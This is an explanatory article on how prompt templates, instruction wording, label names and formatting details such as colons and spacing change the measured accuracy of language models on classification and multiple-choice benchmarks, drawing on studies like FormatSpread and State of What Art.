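# How prompt templates affect the measured accuracy of language models on classification tasks

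## How a labelled text becomes a prompt and a score

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed list of categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or world, sports, business and technology for news stories. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and builds its reply one token at a time. It can classify texts without special training for that task. A user puts the text into a prompt, asks for its category and reads the answer.

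To measure how well a model classifies texts, an evaluator runs it on texts that people have already labelled and calculates its accuracy, the percentage it gets right. Companies and researchers use these percentages to compare models. But the evaluator also has to decide what to write around each text, such as an instruction, colons and line breaks, or a request to answer in one word. These choices change accuracy by different amounts for different models, so a gap between two models' scores may be partly due to the prompt.

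### One film review, from dataset to score

SST-2, a widely used collection of sentences from film reviews, includes the sentence "An entertaining British hybrid of comedy, caper thrills and quirky romance." Its correct label is "positive". *The language of prompting* (2023), a study of which linguistic properties make a prompt successful, uses this sentence as an example. An *item* is a text together with its correct label. The *label set* is the fixed list of answers the model can choose from, here "positive" and "negative".

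Three people judged each phrase in the underlying collection, according to *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, the dataset's description on Hugging Face. The two-way version counts "somewhat positive" as positive and "somewhat negative" as negative, and it leaves out neutral sentences. Some items are fragments, such as a negative one that reads, in full, "hide new secretions from the parental units". The public files do not include labels for the 1,821 test sentences, so evaluators who do their own scoring usually use the 872 labelled sentences in the validation set.

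A bare sentence gives the model no task. The evaluator therefore writes a *template*, a fixed text with a slot in it, and a program fills the slot with one text after another, keeping the labels back for the marking. Everything the model receives besides the item is the *wrapper*. Here is the review in a very plain one:

```
An entertaining British hybrid of comedy, caper thrills and quirky romance.
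All in all, the film was
```

And here it is in a fuller one:

```
You label film reviews for a research project.

Decide whether the review is negative or positive. Reply with one of these two words.
Review: An entertaining British hybrid of comedy, caper thrills and quirky romance.
Sentiment:
```

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, list the plain wrapper among the templates they call minimal. The fuller wrapper is an illustration in the style of their instruction templates, with an added opening line. That line is a *system prompt*, text placed before the user's message that sets general instructions for the model. The instruction for the task follows, and it also fixes the form of the answer. *Delimiters* are the characters that separate the parts, here line breaks, colons and the headings "Review"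 and "Sentiment". The plain wrapper has a single line break and an unfinished sentence. The review and its correct label are the same in both wrappers, and an evaluator who wants to learn the wrapper's effect also uses the same model.

An evaluator can also place labelled items before the new one. These are *few-shot examples*, and a prompt without any is zero-shot. *Prompt Formats*, from the manual of the open-source testing toolkit lm-evaluation-harness, lists ten settings for the text of a prompt, including the instruction, the word before the question and the separator between examples. If each setting had only two possible values, there would be 1,024 wrappers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) presents fifteen wrappers for the same film reviews. One imitates a web page on which critics quote each other. In another, a friend asks whether the film deserves 0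 or 5 stars, so the labels are those two numbers.

Most current models are chat models, whose prompts need another layer of formatting. Developers train a chat model on conversations in which special tokens mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's own turn begin. The pattern of these tokens is the model's *chat template*. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models derived from Mistral-7B that use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. The model still receives the conversation as a single string of tokens to continue, and the markers are part of that string. When two models have different chat templates, an evaluator can therefore give them the same words but must put different markers around them.

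A program must then turn the model's reply into a label. Given the fuller wrapper, the model will probably write only "Positive". Given the plain one, it may well write "a delight from start to finish", which any reader would count as positive but which contains neither label. Pecher and colleagues used a common kind of rule: convert the reply to lower case, look for each label as a separate word, accept the reply if exactly one label appears, and otherwise record a failure. Under this rule, "positive, not negative" also fails, because it contains both labels. The share of replies that yield a valid label is called *parseability*, and low parseability can reduce a score even when the model has understood every review. Pecher and colleagues found that with the minimal templates, models often did no better than random guessing on written replies, because they continued the text. Evaluators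 can avoid this problem with label-probability scoring, which skips the written reply and takes the label the model gives the highest probability.

A label word need not be the category's name. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of early work on prompting, describes three steps: insert the text into the template, find the answer the model scores highest, and map that answer to a category. The mapping can assign "excellent", "fabulous" and "wonderful" to the same category, "very positive". An evaluator who applies such a mapping to the model's continuation of the plain wrapper could count these words as positive and lose fewer replies.

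What remains is arithmetic. Let task *t* have *n* items, and let *yᵢ* be the correct label of item *i*. Model *m*, given item *i* in wrapper *w*, produces a reply from which the program extracts the label *ŷᵢ*, or no label at all. The accuracy is then

A(m, t, w) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not, and a reply without a valid label counts 0. On the 872 validation items of SST-2 a single review is worth about 0.11 percentage points, and an accuracy of 80 per cent means some 698 reviews right. The formula needs all three letters. A table that gives "SST-2: 80" for a model has fixed *m* and *t* and left the reader to guess *w*. The extraction rule matters too, and two evaluators can compare their values of A only if they hold it constant. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* makes it a separate stage, the filter, between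 the model's response and the score.

### Multiple-choice tests as classification

Many well-known benchmarks, or standard test sets, are multiple-choice exams, which are scored as classification tasks. MMLU, for example, consists of questions with four options each, so the label set is A to D. Each item has one correct label, and accuracy is the same mean over items.

Multiple-choice exams differ from text classification in what the prompt has to contain. In SST-2 the labels mean the same thing for every review, so the evaluator can list them in the prompt or leave them out, as the plain wrapper does. In an exam the options change with every question, and the letter B has no meaning until the prompt assigns it to an answer, so the prompt has to list the options. Even the simplest exam wrapper therefore shows the model its possible replies. Exam prompts also require choices that film reviews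 don't, such as how to order the options and whether to label them with letters or numbers.

Listing the options in the prompt is a convention, and an earlier convention left them out. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2023) describes this traditional procedure, in which the model received only the question and the evaluator chose the option whose wording the model gave the highest probability, after correcting for length and similar factors. lm-evaluation-harness still offers both layouts, so "accuracy on MMLU" can refer to two rather different tasks.

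### From trained classifiers to prompts

Prompt templates are a fairly recent concern, because older classifiers did not use them. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan trained three standard learning algorithms on film reviews. The best result came from a support vector machine that received a record of which words occurred in each review. It classified 82.9 per cent correctly, against 58 and 64 per cent for word lists that two graduate students had drawn up by hand. The form of the input already affected accuracy, since the same method reached only 72.8 per cent when given word counts. But the researchers trained the classifier afresh for each form of input, so it was never tested on a form it had not been trained on.

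According to Liu and colleagues, it became standard between 2017 and 2019 to take a model trained broadly on raw text and fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights on labelled examples of the task. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, combined fine-tuning with prompts. They rewrote each item with a *pattern*, such as a restaurant review followed by "All in all, it was" and a blank, and used a *verbalizer* to translate the star ratings into words that could fill the blank, from "terrible" to "great". When they tested the model on a set of news stories without any training on the task, accuracy averaged 69.5 per cent across their patterns and reached 79.4 per cent with the best one. A few months later Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, a model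 with 175 billion weights. Instead of fine-tuning it for each task, they gave it an instruction and typically between 10 and 100 solved examples. For two-way classification they gave the labels meaningful names, such as "True" and "False", and scored the task like multiple choice. A new classifier now took only a few lines of text, but its accuracy could be unstable. Zhao and colleagues gave a smaller version of GPT-3 four solved film reviews and found that its accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent depending on the order of the four reviews.

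### The wrapper as a confound

A confound is a second factor that changes along with the one being studied, so the result alone cannot show which of them produced it. If the patients who take a new drug are also younger than the rest, age is a confound. When two laboratories test their models with different wrappers, the wrapper is a confound, because the difference between their scores reflects both the models and the wrappers.

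The natural remedy is a *shared prompt*, one wrapper for every model in the comparison. It cures half of the trouble. To see which half, split each score on a given task into four parts:

A(m, t, w) = overall mean + model effect + wrapper effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average over the wrappers lies from the overall mean, and the wrapper effect is how far a wrapper's average over the models lies from that mean. The *model-by-prompt interaction* is the remainder, or the extra points a particular model gains or loses with a particular wrapper. The overall mean and the wrapper effect cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's under the same wrapper, so a wrapper that lowers every model's score by three points doesn't change their order. The interaction does not cancel, because it differs between models.

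An invented example shows how little it takes. Two models, A and B, each classify the same items under two wrappers, and the accuracies in per cent are exact, with no sampling error:

| Invented scores | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| Model B | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Wrapper mean | 80 | 77 | 78.5 |

Model B scores one point higher than model A on average, so the model effects are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. Scores average three points higher under wrapper 1 than under wrapper 2, so the wrapper effects are +1.5 and −1.5. From the overall mean of 78.5 and these effects alone, model A under wrapper 1 should score 78.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 79.5. It scores 82, so the interaction is +2.5. The same calculation gives −2.5 for A under wrapper 2 and B under wrapper 1, and +2.5 for B under wrapper 2.

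Without the interaction, B would lead by one point under both wrappers, 80.5 to 79.5 under wrapper 1 and 77.5 to 76.5 under wrapper 2. With it, A leads by four points under wrapper 1 and B leads by six under wrapper 2. An evaluator who used only one wrapper would have run a fair test, since both models received the same words, but would have had no sign that the other wrapper reversed the ranking.

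Giving each model the wrapper that suits it best, a *per-model prompt*, doesn't settle which model is better either. Model A then scores 82 and model B scores 80, so A wins although B has the higher mean. The better choice depends on whether the user will tune a prompt. Model A has more to gain from tuning because its *spread*, the highest minus the lowest accuracy across the wrappers, is eight points, and B's is two. Measuring how large the interaction is in real data, relative to the other parts of a score, requires estimating variance components from more than two wrappers.

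Such reversals occur with real models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested open models on 53 tasks, using formats that differed only in details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, led the other by at least two points under one format, the probability that the other led by at least two points under a different format was 0.141. In 76 per cent of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so chance in the selection of items is unlikely to explain most of them. The formats that helped one model were also only weakly related to those that helped another, and Sclar and colleagues concluded that an arbitrary fixed format can confound comparisons between models.

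## The wording of the instruction and the labels

Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting. An evaluator can also change the words, in three ways that researchers often fail to distinguish. A *paraphrase* expresses the same content in different words, such as "Judge if the review is negative or positive" instead of "Decide whether the review is negative or positive". A change in *specification* adds or removes information, such as the two permitted answers. A change in the *task definition* alters what counts as correct. For example, if the model should write "positive" only when the reviewer would recommend the film to a friend, some lukewarm reviews should get the other label, but the answer key still has the old one.

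Only the paraphrase is clearly irrelevant to the task. A human annotator would also do badly without a list of categories, so a model's poor accuracy without one is not evidence of a weakness specific to models.

A longer prompt can still describe the wrong task. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of documents in sixteen categories, compares three prompts that list the same category names. One gives only the names, another adds dictionary definitions, and the third defines each category by what the collection contains. In the third prompt, "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which a dictionary definition would not suggest.

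### Paraphrases

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of instruction paraphrases, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances (each item counts once for every model and paraphrase). GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the instructions for 25 tasks, and annotators removed the faulty paraphrases. This left about 240 instructions per task for ten word puzzles, such as writing a word without a given letter, and about 175 per task for fifteen classification and multiple-choice tasks. People wrote the paraphrases for the other 14 tasks, with 7 to 12 for each.

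To see whether the paraphrases ranked the models alike, they used Kendall's W. If *m* instructions each rank *n* models, *Rᵢ* is the sum of model *i*'s ranks and *R̄* is the mean of these sums, then

W = 12 × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

W measures how closely the rankings of the models agree across instructions. It is 1 when the models rank in the same order under every instruction and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the word puzzles and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the classification and multiple-choice tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks, the models ranked in mostly opposite orders under at least one pair of paraphrases. The model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one instruction and ninth with another.

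Some of this is noise. Two hundred paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs, so the worst pair will look bad partly by chance, and each accuracy came from only 100 items, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points. But the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks. The higher agreement on the classification tasks is harder to interpret, because Mizrahi and colleagues ran only the eleven largest open models on them and added an example of the answer format to every prompt. Either choice could have made the rankings more consistent.

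Changing a single word sometimes had a very large effect on accuracy, and the direction of the effect could depend on the model. In the puzzle about the missing letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Not every such pair is a true paraphrase, though. When OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was asked which of two words rhymes with a third, it scored 8 per cent if a comma followed the third word and 85 per cent if a colon did. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so ignorance of rhyme can't explain the 8 per cent. With the comma, the question reads like "which word is a rhyme for 'cat', 'dog' or 'hat'?", which a reader could take as a request for a word that rhymes with any of the three. The colon removes this ambiguity, so it changes the specification of the task.

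Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should test many instructions and choose a summary to suit their purpose. Someone building a single application needs the model's maximum over the instructions, because they can pick the best one. A developer who wants to describe a model in general needs the average. For a product that covers many tasks they proposed a combined score:

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

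On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b tied for first place with a maximum of 0.74, but its average was 0.17. Its combined score is therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. Evaluators can probably skip the manual check of the paraphrases because, on nearly all tasks, keeping the faulty ones hardly changed the rankings under any of the three summaries.

The open models in that study had at most 15 billion parameters and date from 2023 or earlier. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They kept the instruction fixed and reworded the items, using synonyms in one version and changing the sentence structure in another, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered the models' scores by 7.72 points on average, and the new sentence structures lowered them by 1.64.

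The models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.98 after the synonyms and 0.99 after the rearrangement. The top three models scored 86.1, 85.5 and 84.9 per cent on the original questions and about 76.4, 76.1 and 76.1 on the reworded ones. The three lost similar amounts, though the first model's lead over the third shrank from 1.2 points to 0.3. Rankings changed more (τ between 0.87 and 0.93) on two tests that don't involve classification, in which models extract a passage from a text or write clinical answers.

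It is doubtful that the synonyms preserved the meaning. In one question about Maslow's theory of motives, the rewording changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original option is the theory's name, so the reworded question is harder for people too. Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. The smallest models may account for much of this correlation. Gemma-3-270m started at 13.3 per cent and Llama-3.2-1B at 25.7 per cent. Neither is much above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The pattern is weak among the stronger models. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 percentage points, for example, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 9.4.

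### Prompts that leave the task open

Pecher and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from prompts that don't say what the task is. They wrote ten minimal and ten instruction templates for each kind of task and ran them on seven datasets: film reviews (SST-2), news stories (AG News), descriptions of emotions (ISEAR) and four multiple-choice tests. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow instructions.

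On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal templates and by 2 to 3 points across the instruction templates. Average accuracy was only about 3 points higher with the instruction templates, so the main benefit of a clear instruction was more consistent results. An evaluator who used a single minimal template could have measured almost any accuracy within the 20-to-30-point range.

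The results for text classification were less consistent. On AG News, the minimal templates beat the instruction templates for every model. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B, mostly in their base versions, also often did better with minimal templates on the other text datasets. Pecher and colleagues suspect that small or old models struggle with longer instructions, or that the models had seen the dataset in training. Neither explanation has been tested, and the wording of the templates could also be a cause. The instruction templates call AG News's science and technology category just "technology", and one of them introduces the story itself with the word "Topic".

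The probabilities of the label words help explain the instability. When Pecher and colleagues scored by label probability, the minimal templates gave the labels probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the program was choosing among words that the model was very unlikely to write. Templates with instructions gave the labels much higher probabilities. Templates that gave the labels more probability also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.34 for Llama-2-13B. Some templates did well with tiny probabilities, so a low value suggests a bad prompt but doesn't prove it.

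A low score could also mean that the model had worked out the right answer but failed to express it. To check, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the activations (the internal numbers) of each layer to predict the correct label. For film reviews and news stories, the classifier did about equally well with either kind of template. On the multiple-choice tests, it was about 10 points less accurate with the minimal templates, so there the poor prompt had affected the model's processing as well as its reply. A known weakness of this method is that a classifier trained on many labelled items can learn part of the task itself, even if the model does not use that information.

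Two solved examples per label were the most reliable remedy. They raised accuracy and reduced its variation for both kinds of template, and these effects were largest in instruction-tuned models. Calibration, which corrects the label probabilities, helped slightly less and was less consistent. Examples show the model the labels and the form of the answer, so their success fits the argument about missing information.

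Omitting the answer format from a prompt can badly hurt measured accuracy. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) tried prompts that contained the correct answer, in the form "The answer is 0". Two Flan-T5 models still failed. The larger one tended to reply in words when the scoring program required a number, but stopped when the prompt listed the numbered options.

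### Annotators' codebooks as prompts

Even the instruction templates of Pecher and colleagues are only a sentence or two long. Researchers usually give human annotators a *codebook*, a document that defines each category, explains how to classify borderline cases and includes worked examples. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts for two GPT-5.4 and two Qwen 3.5 models. In one task, the models separated promises from empty talk in the chat messages of a game. In the other two, they judged how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed, first in a voting game and then in a set of coordination games. The shortest prompt had one line about the categories, while the full codebooks were 1,000 to 1,500 words long.

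| Accuracy, per cent | Promises: one line | Promises: codebook | Promises: codebook and examples | Voting game: one line | Voting game: codebook | Voting game: codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.2 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.9 | 64.3 | 72.0 | 52.5 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 | 66.2 | 86.7 | 50.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 78.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 82.8 |

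With the codebook and its examples, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 82 to 88 per cent of items across the three tasks. Çelebi and Penczynski report this range for all four models, but their own results go as low as 68 per cent.

In the promise task, the choice of model accounted for 98 per cent of the explained variation in accuracy and the written definitions added almost nothing, whereas in the voting game the classification instructions accounted for 58 per cent. Çelebi and Penczynski reason that a model's training already covers what a promise is, but levels of strategic reasoning are a technical notion that the prompt has to explain. But in the promise task, adding 21 examples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14 points even when the prompt already included the full codebook. Training may have supplied the general concept of a promise, with examples still needed to show what these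 annotators counted as one.

The amount of detail in the prompt also changed how the models compared. In the voting game, GPT-5.4 scored lowest of the four models with the one-line prompt, although the margins of error overlap. It led Qwen 3.5 9B by more than ten points with the codebook, but by only about one point with both the codebook and the examples. All four models received the same prompt each time. The gap an evaluator reports between two models on this task therefore also reflects how detailed the prompt was.

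Reasoning before the answer did not make up for missing definitions. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in the voting game by 11.5 points with the one-line prompt and made no significant difference with the codebook.

### The names of the labels

Label names can give a model information about the categories. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, models sorted texts into several categories with either meaningful or abstract label names. Meaningful names gave better results at every number of examples tested, so examples never fully made up for abstract names. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment on Reddit replies to misinformation that changed only the label wording and kept the models and correct answers the same. More descriptive labels helped only when they fitted the way people discussed the topic.

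When an evaluator scores a multiple-choice test by the probability of each option's text, the wording of the options affects measured accuracy, as the wording of labels does. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They trained an English model on a large collection of texts and a Spanish model on a translation of the same texts, so that both training sets contained the same facts. They then tested each model on the same school science questions in its own language.

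Test programs often keep the words "Question:" and "Answer:" in English whatever the language of the test. With these words around Spanish questions, the one-billion-parameter Spanish model scored 66.3 per cent, 5.3 points behind the equivalent English model. With "Pregunta:" and "Respuesta:" it scored 67.6 per cent and the gap fell to 4.0 points, so the English words had caused about a quarter of what looked like a difference in knowledge.

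Switching to Spanish template words raised the log-probability of the correct option's first token by a median of 1.03, which makes that token about 2.8 times as likely. It also raised the log-probability of the wrong options' first tokens by 0.89, so the correct options gained only a small advantage. The log-probabilities of later tokens barely changed. When the prompt also included five solved examples, the gap was 1.8 points.

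To remove the rest, Janeiro and colleagues propose ParaEval, which gives every option several wordings. If *aᵢⱼ* is wording *j* of option *i* and *q* is the question, the chosen option is

ŷ = argmaxᵢ maxⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

so each option competes with its most probable wording. On these questions the Spanish model then finished 0.3 points ahead. The wrong options need paraphrases too: when the researchers reworded only the correct answers and kept the best version of each, accuracy rose by 8 to 14 points, a gain that comes from giving one side more attempts. ParaEval is also no general route to higher scores, since the English model's accuracy fell by about 2 points. Some of the original wrong options had been clumsy enough to dismiss by their phrasing.

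### How much underspecification explains

Çelebi and Penczynski take the argument of Pecher and colleagues further and suggest that sensitivity to wording is probably an artefact of underspecified prompts or small models. Their best evidence is a paraphrase test in which they translated the codebook prompts into Turkish or German and back into English. When the prompts included no examples, accuracy changed by less than one point for all four models. GPT-5.4 also did about as well with the raw codebook, which still contained payment details and software notes for the annotators. They propose rewording a prompt to check it, because if the results change, the prompt probably lacks information.

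The narrow spread that Pecher and colleagues found is weaker evidence than it looks, because their instruction templates are more alike than their minimal ones. All ten instruction templates for MMLU call for a letter as the answer, put the question after the instruction and end with "Answer:". The minimal ones end in various ways, including "I think it is", "Everything points to" and nothing at all. Ten similar prompts would give similar scores even if specifying the task made no difference. A fairer test would use the same amount of variation in both sets.

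Missing information also can't explain the effect of "excludes" and "lacks", because either word tells a reader exactly what to write and the models had been trained to follow instructions. The models' weakness is the more likely cause, which is why the argument's qualification about small models is necessary. Rewording also affects large models. In Brittlebench, a test that Janeiro and colleagues cite, changes that kept the meaning lowered frontier models' scores by up to 12 per cent.

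A paraphrase can also change labels without changing accuracy. If it turns 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but in a two-label task 12 per cent of the answers have changed. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which labels work tasks by their exposure to automation, tested how rewording a detailed prompt affects the labels. GPT-5.4 wrote three paraphrases of the prompt that kept every rule and numerical threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite relabelled 1,000 tasks with each. Its labels for whether a task was exposed at all matched the original ones for 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 per cent of tasks.

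Part of that disagreement may have nothing to do with wording, because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. The choice of items probably matters as well. The 1,000 tasks were spread evenly over the levels of exposure, and most of the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Çelebi and Penczynski, by contrast, kept only messages on which two annotators had agreed, which removes many of the doubtful cases in which a small change in wording could change the model's answer. They call their material a best case, with formal definitions and a narrow vocabulary.

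More information does not help every model equally, either. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate essays from three British universities. They gave each model 27 prompts, combining three levels of marking criteria (none, a summary or the full rubric), three levels of information about the usual distribution of marks, and three procedures for reaching a mark. The prompts differ in more than wording, since each factor changes the information the model receives or the procedure it should follow.

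The three factors accounted for different shares of the variation in error among the 27 prompts, depending on the model. For Gemini, the criteria accounted for 57 per cent, and the other two factors had no significant effect. The marking procedure was the largest factor for GPT-5.4 (35 per cent) and Claude (32 per cent), and the information about marks accounted for another 24 per cent for Claude. These shares are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model. The interval for Gemini's 57 per cent runs from 29 to 78 per cent.

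Corsi and colleagues also stress the gap between the best and worst configurations, which is about 4 to 5 marks of typical error at each university. But at all three universities the best and worst results came from different models, so the gap reflects differences between the models as well as the prompts. The results for Gemini alone are more informative. With the full rubric, it produced the best result at one university and the worst at another, where giving every essay the average mark would have been more accurate. At the third university, the best result came from Gemini with no rubric. Each of these results is the best or worst of many combinations tested on about 50 essays, so luck played some part.

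## Delimiters, spacing and layout

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) defines format-only edits as changes to layout, delimiters and formatting that keep every word and number. For example, a colon may become a dash, or the heading "Answer" may move to a new line. These edits remove no information from the instruction, so if one has a large effect on accuracy, missing information is a less likely cause than it would be with a vague instruction.

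### Generating equivalent formats

To measure these effects, an evaluator needs many plausible formats with the same meaning. Sclar and colleagues generated them with a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a format from parts. The basic part is a field, made up of a heading such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. One rule joins fields into a complete format, and another builds a list of answer options. Everything else is a choice among fixed values. Separators include colons, dashes and line breaks, and spaces, line breaks or double bars can join the fields. Headings can be in capitals, lower case or title case. Option markers can be digits, letters or Roman numerals, in styles such as "(A)", "A." and "[A]".

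The film review from SST-2 could appear in either of these formats:

```
Review: An entertaining British hybrid of comedy, caper thrills and quirky romance.
Sentiment:
```

```
REVIEW - An entertaining British hybrid of comedy, caper thrills and quirky romance. || SENTIMENT -
```

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and their headings differ only in capitalization, if at all. Some restrictions keep the formats natural. A separator cannot contain a line break if the fields share a line, and two separators that match in the original format change together. When the option markers change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. Sclar and colleagues also kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed within each task, because reordering examples can change accuracy by itself.

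### Searching the formats under a fixed budget

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model calls for a single task. FormatSpread, the search program that Sclar and colleagues wrote, estimates the spread with far fewer. It treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, and chooses among them by a method called Thompson sampling:

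1. The evaluator samples a set of formats and fixes a budget of *E* calls, each of which tests one item in one format.
2. Every format starts with the same guess about its accuracy, in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its parameters are β = 5 and α = 5x/(1 − x), where *x* is the model's accuracy with the task's original format. The mean of the curve, α/(α + β), is then *x*. (The program never lets α start below 1.1.)
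3. The program draws a random value from each format's curve and picks the format with the highest draw.
4. It tests that format on a small batch of new items, such as 20, then adds the number of right answers to α and the number of wrong ones to β.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has used *E*/2 calls, which gives it a candidate for the best format.
6. It spends the remaining calls on finding the worst format. The procedure is the same, except that the lowest draw wins, and all earlier counts carry over.

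The difference in accuracy between the two formats is the estimated spread. Suppose the original format scores 60 per cent, so that every format starts with α = 7.5 and β = 5. A format that gets 15 of its first 20 items right moves to α = 22.5 and β = 10, which raises its mean to 69 per cent and narrows its curve. Formats with few tests have wide curves that sometimes produce a high draw, so the program keeps testing them. A format that has failed on many items rarely produces the highest draw, so it uses little more of the budget.

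With 51,200 model calls and 320 formats, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another bandit method came within 11.

An improvement from one small edit to a format is almost no help in predicting the effect of the next, so starting from one format and keeping each edit that helps may not lead to a good one. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps in 32.4 per cent of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 per cent for the others, close to the one-third expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

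### The spreads of 2023

Sclar and colleagues first tested ten random formats for each of their 53 tasks. The median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. They then ran FormatSpread with 320 formats on two models that were expensive to test. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and testing it cost under 10 dollars per task on average. A compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6.

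The two models' results are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored GPT-3.5 on its written replies and LLaMA-2-70B by label probability. This difference probably understates GPT-3.5's advantage, because the smaller open models had median spreads of 12 to 28 points when scored on written replies, well above those from label probabilities.

The spread also depends on the number of formats tested, because adding formats can widen it but not narrow it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of tasks. The spread is a poor guide to how a typical format performs. For LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across 500 formats was about 4 points on the median task, so a format picked at random will usually score much nearer the average than either extreme.

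Still, a single edit sometimes changed accuracy drastically. In one task, the model decides whether a passage concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent under label-probability scoring. Guessing among the four labels would give about 25 per cent, so with the colons the model systematically ranked wrong labels first. On written replies, however, the prompt with colons scored 61.2 per cent, against 33.2 per cent without them. Most edits had much smaller effects. About 11 per cent changed accuracy by 5 points or more under label-probability scoring, and 24 per cent did so on written replies.

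The separator after a heading and the numbering style often affected accuracy independently, but capitalization and the brackets around option markers had almost no consistent effect across formats. Changing the case could still alter accuracy in a particular format, but a general rule such as "write headings in capitals" would not have helped.

### Transfer between models

A format that works well for one model may not work well for another, so an evaluator cannot assume that one format will suit them all. Sclar and colleagues checked how often two models agreed on which of two formats was better. By chance, they would agree on 50 per cent of pairs. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B agreed on 57 per cent, LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B on 56 per cent, and Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version on 61 per cent.

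Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, reached a similar conclusion with 21 models and four classification datasets, including SST-2 and AG News. Their templates vary the words around the item as well as the separators, so that a news story's label might follow "Topic:" or "This is about". They ran 30 templates, listed the ten best for each model, and measured the overlap between two models' lists as

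overlap = (templates on both lists) / (templates on at least one list)

The overlap exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs of models, and pairs from the same family often fell below it too. Passing 0.5 requires seven shared templates out of ten, while two unrelated lists would share three or four and score about 0.2. Pairs that fell short of 0.5 may therefore still have shared more templates than unrelated lists would.

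Even with the same model, the best templates also changed when Voronov and colleagues changed the few-shot examples or the method of computing label probabilities. The template is therefore a confound whenever papers compare prompting methods using different templates.

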